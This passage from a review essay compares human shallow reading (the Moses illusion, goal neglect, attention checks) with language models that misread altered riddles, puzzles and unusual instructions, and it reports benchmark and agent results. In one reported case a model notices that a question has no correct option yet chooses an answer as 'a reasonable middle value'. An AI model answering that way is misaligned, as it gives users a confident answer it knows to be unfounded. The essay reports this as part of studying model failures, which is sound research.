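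Telling people to put accuracy ahead of speed also reduces the illusion. In a 1997 study, van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans told one group of participants to be fast and accurate and another to be accurate however long they took. The illusion rate was 32.9% in the first group and 18.3% in the second. However, Büttner reports that the second group also rejected more normal questions, so part of the improvement may again be due to suspicion.

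Money has a smaller effect. Speckmann and Unkelbach added bonuses and penalties to their multiple-choice test, for which every student received a flat €4. One group gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, a second gained or lost 15 cents, and a third received only the flat fee. Students could answer "don't know" without penalty. In the first of two experiments, the illusion weakened as the stakes rose. In the second, the trend went the same way but wasn't significant.

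Across both experiments, with 613 students, the average number of illusions on 20 distorted questions fell from 8.92 with no incentive to 7.78 with the higher incentive. Students with money at stake skipped more questions, but the number of correct answers didn't change reliably. They seem to have become more cautious about answering, without getting clearly better at finding the error. Speckmann and Unkelbach calculate that they paid about €4 per student to prevent one illusion.

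The answer format seems to matter little. Listing the answers in a new random order for each question made no reliable difference. In the second money experiment, Speckmann and Unkelbach replaced the option "can't say" with "This question can't be answered in this form", and students fell for 1.08 fewer illusions on average than in the first. That difference is nearly as large as the effect of the higher payment, but the two experiments used different students, so the wording may not be the cause.

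### What the task requires

According to the theory of good-enough processing, people should read more deeply when the task requires it. Frances found eight studies that tested this claim directly. Three varied the sentences instead of the task, for example by changing what was in focus or how well a wrong word fitted. Those three are better evidence about what makes an error easy to miss than about how the task affects reading.

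A study by Swets and colleagues tests the claim better. People read ambiguous sentences, including one about the humiliation of "the maid of the princess who scratched herself", where either woman could have done the scratching. Readers who expected only superficial questions read these sentences faster than versions with a single meaning, as if they hadn't tried to decide who was meant. Readers who expected questions about the scratching did not read the ambiguous sentences faster.

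Dwivedi found something similar with "Every boy climbed a tree", which most people take to mean that several trees were climbed. When the next sentence mentioned only one tree, readers slowed down if the task included questions about the number of trees. Without those questions, the mismatch had no measurable effect on reading times.

The main evidence against the theory comes from German speakers who judged whether a sentence was plausible and then answered a question about who did what in it. Some judged plausibility correctly but then named the wrong person or thing. Both tasks require working out who did what, so a difference in processing depth can't easily explain the result. As with misread passives, the researchers attribute the errors to memory.

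Frances concludes that task difficulty affects how deeply people read to some extent, but that the evidence is "not unequivocal". Frances also considers the theory too vague to be proved wrong, because its supporters can fit most results to it afterwards. The theory doesn't specify which questions should lead to deeper reading, or whether depth is a matter of degree.

Even so, readers in the successful studies had some indication of which part of the sentence they would need, such as a question about who scratched herself. The payments gave readers a reason to be careful but no indication of where to look. The same may apply to instructions. "Follow the project's rules carefully" is a request for effort, while "Before you edit the changelog, state where the new entry goes" requires the detail that the agent might otherwise miss.

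### Awkward fonts and nearby errors

One theory holds that people read more critically when reading feels difficult. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, gave 32 students two trivia questions, printed either in clear black Arial or in grey Brush Script, a font that imitates handwriting. In Arial, 88% of students answered "two" to the Moses question, compared with 53% in Brush Script. A second experiment asked 60 students what swallowed Joshua, though in the Bible the man swallowed by a great fish is Jonah. The illusion rate was 47% in the clear font and 23% in the harder-to-read one.

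Song and Schwarz argue that hard-to-read text feels less familiar, so people trust their first answer less. They point to a normal question about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. The share who correctly answered "Switzerland" fell from 88% in the clear font to 53% in the hard-to-read one. If the hard-to-read font had only made people pay more attention, they shouldn't have done worse. In the second experiment, however, the drop from 63% to 50% wasn't statistically significant.

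Allen, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, repeated the first experiment online with 52 people, following a preregistered plan. Of the 51 who knew the story of Noah, 92% showed the illusion in the clear font and 69% in the awkward one, a barely significant difference (p = 0.04). If one more person had answered "two" in the awkward font, the difference would have missed the usual threshold for significance.

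Monteiro (2024) reports in *Replication of Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* that the font made no reliable difference to how the same 52 people answered the Switzerland question. The replication therefore supports the effect on the Moses question, but not the main evidence for Song and Schwarz's explanation of it. The effect may instead have occurred because people paid more attention to a strange font.

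Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, found that awkward fonts had no effect on how many maths problems people solved when the obvious answer was wrong. They combined an earlier experiment that had suggested a benefit with 16 attempts to replicate it. Given this result and the small samples in the Moses studies, the font effect reported in those studies is weakly supported.

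Hsu and Kaiser (2025), in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, tested whether a sign of trouble such as a typing error makes people read more deeply, as an awkward font might. In three studies, they added a second error, such as a typo or a missing word, to sentences that already contained a wrong word. The second error seemed to distract people from the first, and there was no clear evidence that noticing it led to deeper processing. Readers who find one error may feel they can stop looking. It is also possible, based on noisy-channel correction, that a typo makes the writer look careless, so readers are more willing to treat another odd word as a slip.

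### Reading in a second language and reading as an expert

Working in a second language could make people read more or less closely. They often read more slowly, which gives them more time to notice a strange word, but they also spend more effort on grammar and vocabulary. Frances describes a replication, with Chinese learners of English, of the study by Swets and colleagues. Like native speakers, the learners read ambiguous sentences faster than unambiguous ones, and the kind of question they expected affected how they read. This suggests that task demands matter in a second language too. It doesn't show that people miss fewer wrong words in a second language, so there is little support so far for the idea that using one makes people read more closely.

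The evidence on expertise is more direct. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise Effects in the Moses Illusion*, gave graduate students in biology and history distorted questions from both fields. The students fell for fewer in their own field. They still fell for some, even when the wrong words were bold and underlined, so they probably hadn't just skipped over those words.

Expertise may work differently with instructions. When a historian reads a trivia question with a wrong word in it, the word conflicts with a fact the historian knows. An experienced programmer who reads "New changelog entries go at the bottom" knows that they usually go at the top, but here the unexpected word is correct. Experience might make "bottom" stand out, or it might make the usual order so automatic that the programmer barely reads the line. The experiments on trivia questions don't show which is more likely.

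### Failing to read an instruction

Survey respondents have to carry out instructions, so they are a closer parallel to an agent at work. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional Manipulation Checks*, showed participants a page headed "Sports Participation", with a block of text followed by a question about which sports they played regularly and a list of options. The text told them to ignore the question and click on the heading instead. In the first study, 46% of 213 students failed to do so.

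Failing the check also predicted how people responded elsewhere in the survey. Participants who passed showed a well-known effect in which people will pay more for the same beer from an expensive hotel than from a run-down shop. This effect depends on a small difference in wording, and participants who failed the check didn't reliably show it.

In a second study, participants who failed had to try again until they followed the instruction. Their results on later tasks then resembled those of people who had passed the first time. They had been able to follow the instruction all along, and having to go back to it also changed how they approached the rest of the survey.

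Experience with surveys matters too. In three online studies, *Attentive Turkers* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2016) found that people who regularly take paid surveys on Amazon's Mechanical Turk passed attention checks more often than college students did. They also did better on unfamiliar checks, so they weren't only recognising a trick they had seen before. They may have learned that survey pages can contain hidden instructions, which would give them a reason to look in a particular place that payment for correct answers doesn't.

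These checks mostly seem to catch people who don't read the text. The question about sports makes sense without it, and someone who has filled in many forms can answer at once. But a click on "football" doesn't show whether the person skipped the text or skimmed it and took it for a standard introduction. Only skimming would be shallow processing. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to record eye movements or ask people immediately afterwards what the text had told them to do.

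### Failing to use a rule one knows

In other experiments, people understand a rule and can repeat it, but don't act on it. Duncan and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the Frontal Lobe*, showed people a rapid series of paired letters and digits, one on each side of the screen. Participants had to read out the letters on one side and ignore the other. Near the end of each series, a plus or minus sign appeared in the middle. A plus meant to watch the right side from then on, and a minus meant the left.

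Some people ignored the sign and carried on with the same side, even though they could explain afterwards what the sign meant. Duncan and colleagues call this goal neglect. It was especially common among people with low scores on tests of general intelligence and among patients with frontal lobe damage, but it can occur in many healthy people too. It is more likely when a task is new, when people get little feedback about their errors and when they have to meet several requirements at once.

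The last condition could mean that people are too busy to react to the sign, or that they have too many rules to keep organised. In *Goal Neglect and Spearman's g*, Duncan and colleagues (2008) tested these explanations separately. Making one part of the task more demanding while people performed it did not make them neglect another part. Neglect depended instead on the complexity of the instructions as a whole. People who had learned rules for an additional part of the task showed more neglect, even on trials where they didn't need those rules.

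Duncan and colleagues suggest that people turn instructions into a mental model of the task before they begin. The parts of this model compete, and when there are many, a vulnerable part can go unused even though the person still remembers it. This would explain why extra rules impair performance even when they don't apply.

Goal neglect thus occurs at a later stage than failing an instructional check. Most people who click on "football" probably never took in the instruction to click on the heading. People who ignore the plus sign understood what it meant and still remember, but fail to act on it when it appears. In the Moses illusion, people read the wrong name but don't fully compare it with what they know.

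The evidence for goal neglect depends on people recalling the rule without looking it up. In Duncan's task, the instructions are no longer on the screen, so a correct explanation shows that the person learned them. A correct answer from an agent is weaker evidence of learning, because the agent can usually reread the rule when asked.

The two failures also respond to different changes, which suggests a way to tell them apart in agents. Suppose that "New changelog entries go at the bottom" is one of forty rules in a context file. If the agent tends to skip over the file, as survey participants skip over a block of text, repeating the rule in the developer's request should help. If the failure resembles goal neglect, the agent should also do better when the other thirty-nine rules are deleted, even those unrelated to the task. Deleting them would also make the remaining rule easier to find,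 so a careful test would replace them with text of the same length that contains no instructions.

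## Language models given illusion sentences, altered riddles and counterintuitive instructions

Language models can take many of the same tests as people, and researchers began with Moses-type trivia questions. In 2023, Cai and colleagues put ChatGPT through twelve psycholinguistic experiments and reported that it glossed over errors much as people do. In the same year, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski compared successive OpenAI models and found that illusory answers became more common as the earlier GPT-3 models grew, then largely disappeared in ChatGPT. The two studies' findings on ChatGPT don't fully agree, and the models in both are long out of date.

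The Moses question is a poor test for newer models because books and websites often quote it with the explanation that the man was Noah. A model that corrects the question may just be recalling that explanation. Later studies mostly used material where recall and careful reading lead to different answers.

### Illusions that fade or grow with the size of the model

Paape tested two illusions about negation on Pythia, a family of models that differ in size but were trained on the same text. These models only predict the next word.

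The first illusion occurs in sentences such as "The shareholders that no executives misled have ever filed a suit." The word "ever" needs a negative word in the right place, as in "No shareholders have ever filed a suit." Here "no" modifies "executives", so the sentence is ungrammatical, but it can sound fine. The second, which linguists call the depth charge illusion, occurs in the head-injury sentence and in Paape's example, "No detail is too small to be missed."

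Paape cut each sentence off before the critical word and computed the model's 50 likeliest continuations of three tokens (words or parts of words). After sorting these into negative ones, such as "missed" or "ignored", and positive ones, such as "noticed", Paape compared their total probabilities:

Δ = log P(negative continuations) − log P(positive continuations)

A model that combines the meanings correctly should continue "No detail is too small to be" with a word like "noticed", which gives a low Δ. For the shareholder sentences, a "negative" continuation was one with a word like "ever".

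In the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, a "no" in the wrong place prompted more words like "ever" than a "no" in the right place. People never show this pattern. The misplaced "no" is closer to the end of the fragment, so the model was probably relying on distance. In the next larger model, a "no" in the right place prompted more such words than a misplaced one, but a misplaced "no" still prompted more than no negation, which is the illusion people show. The illusion faded as the models grew, and the largest, with 12 billion parameters, didn't show it.

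The depth charge illusion showed the opposite trend. Smaller models mostly chose continuations that fit the literal meaning, and larger ones shifted towards "missed". Even the largest model's continuations were between positive and negative, whereas people overwhelmingly take the negative reading.

This does not fit well with a simple account in which bigger models read more deeply. Paape suggests that the smaller models may have got the depth charge sentences right by ignoring the opening "No" and completing "too small to be", which would mean they were correct because they used less of the sentence. The larger models may have had enough capacity to learn the rare idiom that Fortuin proposed. Human writers use the phrase in its conventional sense, so a model that predicts human text well should too.

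The results also bear on what "shallow" could mean for a model. Paape points out that a model, unlike a human reader, can't lose motivation and doesn't have to process words before the next ones arrive. It could still have learned shortcuts in training, because a shortcut that usually predicts the next word is easy to encode. A learned shortcut should affect every similar sentence, whereas a human reader's care may vary from one occasion to the next.

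Cong and Rayz (2025) also argue that language models show the good-enough processing found in people. Paape cites them for the idea that a model using rough heuristics instead of grammatical rules would resemble a shallow human reader. In both cases the resemblance is in behaviour, and Paape warns against inferring a deeper similarity from it. Paape also tested only one family of models.

### Riddles with the trick removed

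A well-known riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the last "Sunday" to "Monday" and asked the same question. The correct answer is now that Monday is the day after Sunday, but a model that responds to the riddle's familiar outline may still give an answer about a horse.

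They made 30 such pairs. In one original riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because the group is a grandfather, a father and a son. The altered version has four fish. In another original, the lion behind the third door has starved because it hasn't eaten in three years. The altered version changes this to three days and puts an empty room behind the first door.

Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model graded the responses and judged whether each used a trick or took the question literally. A human coder checked 240 of the responses and mostly agreed with the model's grades. The table shows the share of correct responses and the share of genuine riddles that each model could reproduce nearly word for word.

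| Who answered | Genuine riddles reproduced | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
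| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| All nine models | | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Models used a trick in 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles. Difficulty alone should have produced more varied errors.

To measure memorization, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of a genuine riddle and asked it to continue the text exactly. Models that reproduced more riddles also solved more of the genuine ones. For each standard deviation by which a model recalled a riddle better, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. A model with a 50% chance of solving an altered riddle would drop to about 43%.

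This is the most direct evidence so far that familiarity with a text makes a model miss a change in it. It is still a correlation, because nobody controlled which riddles the models had memorized, and a riddle that everyone quotes may also have a more striking trick. Memory isn't the whole explanation, since Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 did but solved far more of the altered ones, using a trick in only about 3% of its responses to them. The two models therefore differ in what they do with a familiar text.

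Fascendini and colleagues report that no model responded in a thinking mode. They explicitly switched this mode off only for Qwen3.5, whose responses kept timing out, and left the other models on their default settings. The study therefore can't show whether writing out intermediate reasoning would have prevented the errors.

### Why people erred in the opposite direction

The 100 human participants each answered six questions on paper, with no time limit. They did much better on the altered riddles than on the genuine ones. When they got a genuine riddle wrong, it was most often because they had taken it literally.

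The participants mostly didn't know the riddles, which could explain why people saw too few tricks while models saw too many. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily count against the comparison with human readers. Fascendini and colleagues excluded trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, but there were only eight. Someone who has never heard the riddle about the horse called Sunday can't mistake an altered version for the familiar one.

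In the Moses experiments, by contrast, researchers chose a story that almost everybody knows and checked that participants knew it. A closer human counterpart to the models' test would have participants memorise riddles and then answer altered versions. Van Oostendorp and Kok's training experiment, in which newly memorised pairs raised the illusion rate, suggests that memorising the riddles would lead people to make more errors, though nobody has shown that they would make as many as the models.

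Another difficulty is that "How is this possible?" implies that something needs explaining. A person who asks it about a cowboy leaving on Monday has either made a mistake or has a trick in mind, so looking for the trick isn't unreasonable. Fascendini and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that a model learns that questions in this form nearly always have a trick. They reply that the model still fails to check whether this question needs one.

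Their reply is fair if the aim is to measure flexible reasoning, but it doesn't help identify the cause of the error. The model may process the riddle shallowly and take "Monday" for "Sunday". It may register "Monday" but infer that the asker meant the famous riddle, which is noisy-channel correction. Or it may register "Monday", treat the question as a new riddle and invent a trick. The one-sentence explanations might help distinguish these causes, but the graders only recorded whether the response used a trick.

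### Reasoning that explains a condition away

Longer written reasoning gives more evidence. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested models on 80 puzzles and 84 maths problems that resemble well-known ones but contain an added or altered condition. The changes make many of the puzzles trivial. For example, one asks how to measure three gallons when one of the jugs holds exactly three gallons.

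The most revealing example alters Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle. In the standard version, a newborn pair takes a month to mature and then produces another pair every month. Each new pair does the same, so the number of pairs in successive months is 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. In the altered version, the pair is permanently infertile, so the answer is one pair however many months pass.

A model without extended reasoning gave this answer. A reasoning model considered the literal meaning, dismissed it as "trivial", decided that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, and calculated the usual growth. The text of another puzzle included an explicit statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs). The model treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

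Inattention poorly explains the rabbit case, because the model included the word "infertile" in its reasoning and changed what it meant. This resembles noisy-channel correction, and Jang and colleagues list it as a recurring pattern called input distrust, in which the reasoning assumes a typo, a translation mistake or some other error in the question. They also describe interpretation overload, in which the model keeps generating new readings of a plain condition, and partial instruction attention, in which it uses only some of the instructions, usually the later or more prominent ones. Partial instruction attention is the closest of the three to shallow processing. Jang and colleagues don't report how often each pattern occurred, so the rabbit example shows that models sometimes explain a condition away, but not that this is the main cause of their errors.

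The correction is also strange because people's repairs depend on which slips writers often make, as Qian and Levy found, and hardly anyone writes "permanently infertile" by accident. The correction can still be the more probable reading under the noisy-channel formula if the standard puzzle is common enough. Suppose a reader expects the standard version a million times for every deliberate variation, and one in 100,000 writers who mean the standard version makes this slip. The slip is then ten times as likely as a deliberate change. A model trained on many copies of a famous puzzle might behave as if its expectations were this skewed, even though people who send a model an altered puzzle have usually altered it on purpose.

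Alternatively, the model might already have settled on the familiar solution, the Fibonacci sequence, when it reaches the word "infertile", and then write whatever makes the condition compatible with that solution. The written reasoning would look the same either way.

Jang and colleagues partly separated these explanations by adding a hint to the Qwen3-32B model's response, stating that the problem contained no typographical errors and that the model had to follow the instructions. If the model fails because it treats the instructions as typos, the hint should remove most of the errors. Three versions of the hint raised accuracy on problems adapted from AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, and on problems from another collection from 30.6% to between 32.0% and 40.5%. The same model solved 72.8% and 85.5% of the original problems, which lacked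 the added conditions. Treating instructions as typos may therefore explain some of the errors, but most remained with the hint.

### When more reasoning makes the answer worse

Jang and colleagues also compared models with and without extended reasoning. They sampled 16 responses to each puzzle, and a second model judged whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response contained a step similar to the correct solution. The table, with results from May 2025, shows the share of responses that registered the condition, meaning that the second model found such a step. "Thinking" is either a setting of the same model or, for DeepSeek, a related model trained to reason at length.

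| Model | Correct without thinking | Correct with thinking | Registered the condition without thinking | Registered the condition with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 84.2% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 86.2% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% | 80.0% | 97.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 89.3% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

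With thinking on, the Qwen models registered the condition more often but answered correctly much less often. If overlooking the condition were the only cause of their errors, the two rates should have risen or fallen together. That explanation fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet better, since both of its rates fell.

Jang and colleagues interpret the high scores as evidence that the models understood the condition and overrode it, which may be too strong a conclusion. The second model checked only whether a response contained some step resembling the correct solution, and a model can write such a step without having settled on what the condition means.

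They also measured when the familiar solution takes over. They divided each response into p paragraphs and compared each one with two written solutions, one to the original problem and one to the altered problem. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs that are closer to the original solution:

S = (1/p) × Σ 1[sim(rᵢ, original) > sim(rᵢ, altered)]

Here rᵢ is the i-th paragraph, sim is a measure of similarity between texts, and the bracket is 1 when the paragraph is closer to the original and 0 otherwise. Ratios of up to about 40% made little difference to accuracy, but higher ratios reduced it drastically. In responses that ended with a wrong answer, contamination grew as the reasoning went on.

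As expected, when Qwen3-32B had to stop reasoning and answer after at most 2,000 tokens, its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%. But its accuracy on the original problems fell from 72.8% to 28.7%, so limiting reasoning is hardly a remedy.

The maths results warrant some caution because the answer keys contain mistakes. One sample problem asks for every real number x for which (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) equals 2. The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so a model that correctly answered "3" would have been marked wrong. The puzzles have simpler answers and are probably more reliable, although the 80 questions cover only ten basic puzzles.

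Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found the same general problem when they tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often reproducing the stock solution with a rationale that no longer fitted. Prompts that asked for structured reasoning helped but did not close the gap.

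Their more useful contribution here is a way to label individual reasoning steps. One label covers a step that distorts a fact given in the puzzle, and another covers a step that adds the model's own assumption. A model that restates the puzzle as "the cowboy leaves on Sunday" makes the first kind of error, which would be the wrong paraphrase that shallow processing predicts. A model that adds "the infertility must be temporary" is closer to the second. The labels aren't yet reliable enough to settle which kind of error explains the failures, since an automatic version agreed with human annotators only 71% of the time.

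### Instructions that go against training

Unlike the unusual word in a riddle, which is part of the problem, an unusual rule tells the model what to do. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests models on more instructions of this kind. It reverses conventions that models learn from examples of good answers, such as using tidy lists and commenting code. The test has 1,012 questions in eight categories, half in English and half in Chinese.

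The table gives average scores out of 100 on the English questions, as of September 2025. OpenAI's o3, on its high reasoning setting, scored highest overall. The two versions of Qwen3-235B show how scores differ with and without reasoning before the answer.

| Category and what a correct response requires | o3 | Qwen3-235B, thinking | Qwen3-235B, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction: point out that no answer option is right | 56.7 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
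| Intentional flaws: include a set number of typos | 88.4 | 56.6 | 35.7 |
| Code without comments | 82.9 | 79.7 | 85.4 |
| Unconventional format: give ten tips with no list or paragraph breaks | 68.4 | 57.9 | 21.7 |
| Deliberately wrong answers: get only some of the questions right | 78.9 | 58.4 | 21.9 |
| Induction: answer a simple question that looks like a standard exercise | 70.6 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
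| Changed instructions: follow only the last of several requests | 84.6 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Counterfactual answering: rely on a text that contains a false claim | 82.1 | 68.5 | 51.9 |
| Overall | 75.7 | 54.2 | 40.3 |

GPT-5 scored 73.7 on the English questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.6 and Claude 4 Opus 67.2. A smaller Qwen3 model without thinking scored lowest, at 30.4. Scores on the Chinese questions were mostly similar. All of these models are more than a year old, and current ones may do considerably better.

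Skill at following ordinary instructions didn't guarantee success on the reversed ones. The non-thinking version of Qwen3-235B ranked fifth on IFEval, an older test that uses a program to check whether models followed ordinary instructions, but fifteenth on the reversed instructions. This supports the idea that habit contributes to the failures, because a general weakness in following instructions should have lowered both ranks.

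Only some of the categories resemble the changelog rule. "Do not add comments" and "do not use a list" are clear requirements that conflict with a habit. Question correction contains no unusual instruction. In one example, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model has to choose the total for 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. This is more like the Moses question, because it rests on a false assumption that the model has to point out without being asked.

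Claude 4 Opus noticed an error in one of these questions but answered it anyway. A cup of water weighs 150 grams, and after someone pours out two-thirds of the water it weighs 100 grams. The missing 50 grams are two-thirds of the water, so the water weighed 75 grams and the cup weighs 75 grams, but 75 was not among the four options. The model worked out the right answer, said there might be something wrong with the problem, and then chose 45 grams as "a reasonable middle value", perhaps because it thought it had to pick one of the options. Most people who fall for the Moses question don't report noticing an error.

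A failure in the induction category looks more like shallow processing. The question described an accelerating car in detail, including its weight of 1,500 kilograms, and then asked for the car's weight. The same model set up equations for air resistance and gave an answer of about 91 kilograms. It apparently treated the question as a standard physics exercise, in which the quantity to find is never given.

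### Why thinking helps with some instructions and hurts with others

Zhang, Lei and colleagues conclude that thinking improves performance on counterintuitive instructions, and the overall scores support this. Their result seems to contradict that of Jang and colleagues, who also tested Qwen3 and found that thinking lowered performance.

The conflict largely disappears when the scores are separated by category. Thinking raised Qwen3-235B's score most when the unusual demand was explicit, such as giving wrong answers on purpose or avoiding lists. On question correction, it lowered the score from 34.8 to 5.9. It also lowered the question correction score on the Chinese questions and for a smaller Qwen3 model in both languages. The induction questions also resemble altered puzzles, but thinking lowered the score on them in only one of the four comparisons.

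One explanation is that a model can check its draft against an explicit instruction. It can draft a list, check it against an instruction that forbids lists, and rewrite it. When the only clue is a mismatch inside the problem, longer reasoning may give the model more chances to produce a reason to ignore it. This can't be true of all thinking models, because o3 scored 56.7 on question correction and GPT-5 scored 60.0. Qwen's training may have rewarded it for always choosing one of the options.

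If this explanation is right, thinking should help an agent that reads the changelog rule, as long as the rule comes up in its reasoning at all. In the benchmark, the instruction is usually the main point of a short request, whereas the changelog rule is one line in a file that the model has loaded for some other job.

### Failures that are not misreadings

Several of the failures that Zhang, Lei and colleagues report have little to do with how the model read the instruction. In one task, the model had to write three sentences with one, two and three typos. Claude 4 Opus distributed the typos wrongly and put four in the last sentence. It evidently registered the request for typos but failed to count or place them correctly. In another task, it had to add the letter b to the end of every word. It did so for most of a long answer but missed several words and wrote "unifytb" for "unify", which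 is closer to losing track of the rule than to misreading it.

Sometimes the grading is debatable. GPT-OSS-120B was asked for 23 high-protein foods and told to avoid "bullet point format", and it replied with a numbered list. This counts as a failure on the benchmark, and most users would probably agree, but a numbered list has no bullet points. The model may have taken the instruction more literally than its writer did, which is the opposite of following the usual reading.

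Inability explains fewer of the failures than the average scores suggest. When Zhang, Lei and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each question and kept the best, four of the five models they tested approached or passed a score of 90, so these models could follow most of the instructions at least occasionally. However, a model that succeeds on a question in only 10% of attempts has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.9³²) of succeeding at least once in 32. The result therefore rules out complete inability, but it is compatible with a habit that makes a model fail nine times out of ten.

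### From a wrong answer to its cause

A wrong answer is evidence of the usual reading only if the model could have given the right one and the answer matches the familiar version. Raw accuracy can mislead on both points. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026), which is about small models, therefore counts only the questions that a model answers correctly under the standard instruction. It then measures how often the model gives that same standard answer after an instruction to do something else:

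failure rate = P(standard answer when told to deviate | correct under the standard instruction)

Suppose a weak model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and repeats all 30 answers when told to deviate, while a strong model answers 90 correctly and repeats 45. The weak model appears more obedient because it gives the standard answer to only 30% of all the questions, compared with 45% for the strong model. But as a share of the questions each model first answered correctly, the weak model's failure rate is 100% and the strong model's is 50%.

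The usual reading also has to be usual for the model being tested. Zhang, Lei and colleagues derived their conventions from common training data, but models don't all have the same habits. *ReFormBench* (2026) has each model answer a question without any format rule, then uses that answer to determine which formatting rules would require the model to change its formatting. Huang and colleagues did something similar for coding rules by running tasks with the rule left out.

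A third check is whether the altered problem is hard for some unrelated reason. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a way to test this. In a famous puzzle about chameleons of three colours, two of different colours that meet both change to the third, and the solver has to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. The paper makes the puzzle trivial by letting the purple and yellow chameleons pair up. It then retells this version with football fans, of whom 31 support Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea, and two fans of different teams who meet both switch to the third. If each Spurs fan meets an Arsenal fan, everyone ends up supporting Chelsea. A model that solves the football version but fails the chameleon version can handle the logic, so it must be responding to the resemblance to the famous puzzle.

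Even a result that passes all three checks would show only that the familiar version affected the answer, not how. The written reasoning that Jang and colleagues collected makes simple inattention unlikely in some cases, but there is no such record for models that answer without first writing out their reasoning.

Rewording a condition could help, as in the comparison of two versions of the changelog rule. A sentence explaining that the rabbits can never have young would be harder to misread, or to take for a slip, than the single word "infertile". If most of the errors persisted with the longer wording, the familiar solution would probably be taking over regardless of what the models had read. The Tower of Hanoi case hints at this outcome, since the model solved the familiar puzzle despite a statement made specifically to rule it out, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

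## Experiments with agents under unusual rules

An agent usually finds an unusual rule in a file full of other rules and has to apply it later, in the middle of a longer job, whereas a riddle contains everything the model needs and takes one reply. To study how agents handle this situation, researchers have inserted rules into software projects and simulated workplaces and counted how often agents followed them.

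### A marker that no agent writes by habit

The cleanest test uses a rule that is unusual but almost impossible to misunderstand. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told agents to begin the body of every function they wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". (A function is a named block of code, and a comment is a note that the computer ignores.) McMillan put the rule in a context file, with the explanation that an internal audit system needed the marker. Without the rule, agents wrote the marker in none of 1,669 functions, so its presence in other runs can't be a coincidence.

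McMillan ran Claude Code 1,650 times on two projects, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and scored 16,050 functions. When the rule was near the top of a 250-line context file, the agent marked 67.7% of functions. McMillan then varied four things that developers often worry about in these files.

| Feature | Versions compared | Share of functions marked | Evidence that the feature makes no difference |
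|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the context file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% | Positive support |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Lines 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% | Only a failure to find an effect |
| Number of instruction files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% | Only a failure to find an effect |
| A contradicting rule in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% | Positive support |

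None of the four had a statistically detectable effect, but only the results for length and contradiction are evidence of no effect. For these two, McMillan calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and a range of possible effects. The data were about ten times as likely if length had no effect, and about nineteen times as likely if the contradicting rule had none. The exact ratios depend on how large an effect one expects in advance. For position and number of files, the experiment could have missed differences of up to about six percentage points.

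The most surprising result is for the contradicting rule, which required the agent to keep ordinary comments out of function bodies, a common preference among programmers. This gave the agent a defensible reason to drop the odd marker, but it wrote the marker just as often.

The largest effect McMillan measured was a decline within sessions. With each further function the agent wrote, the odds that it included the marker fell by about 5.6%. If an agent starts by marking 70% of functions, ten further functions at that rate would bring the figure down to about 57%. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and hadn't planned to test it, so it needs replication. The pattern also varied across the three tasks that involved many functions. One showed no detectable decline, one showed a decline of about 4.5% per function, and one about 17%.

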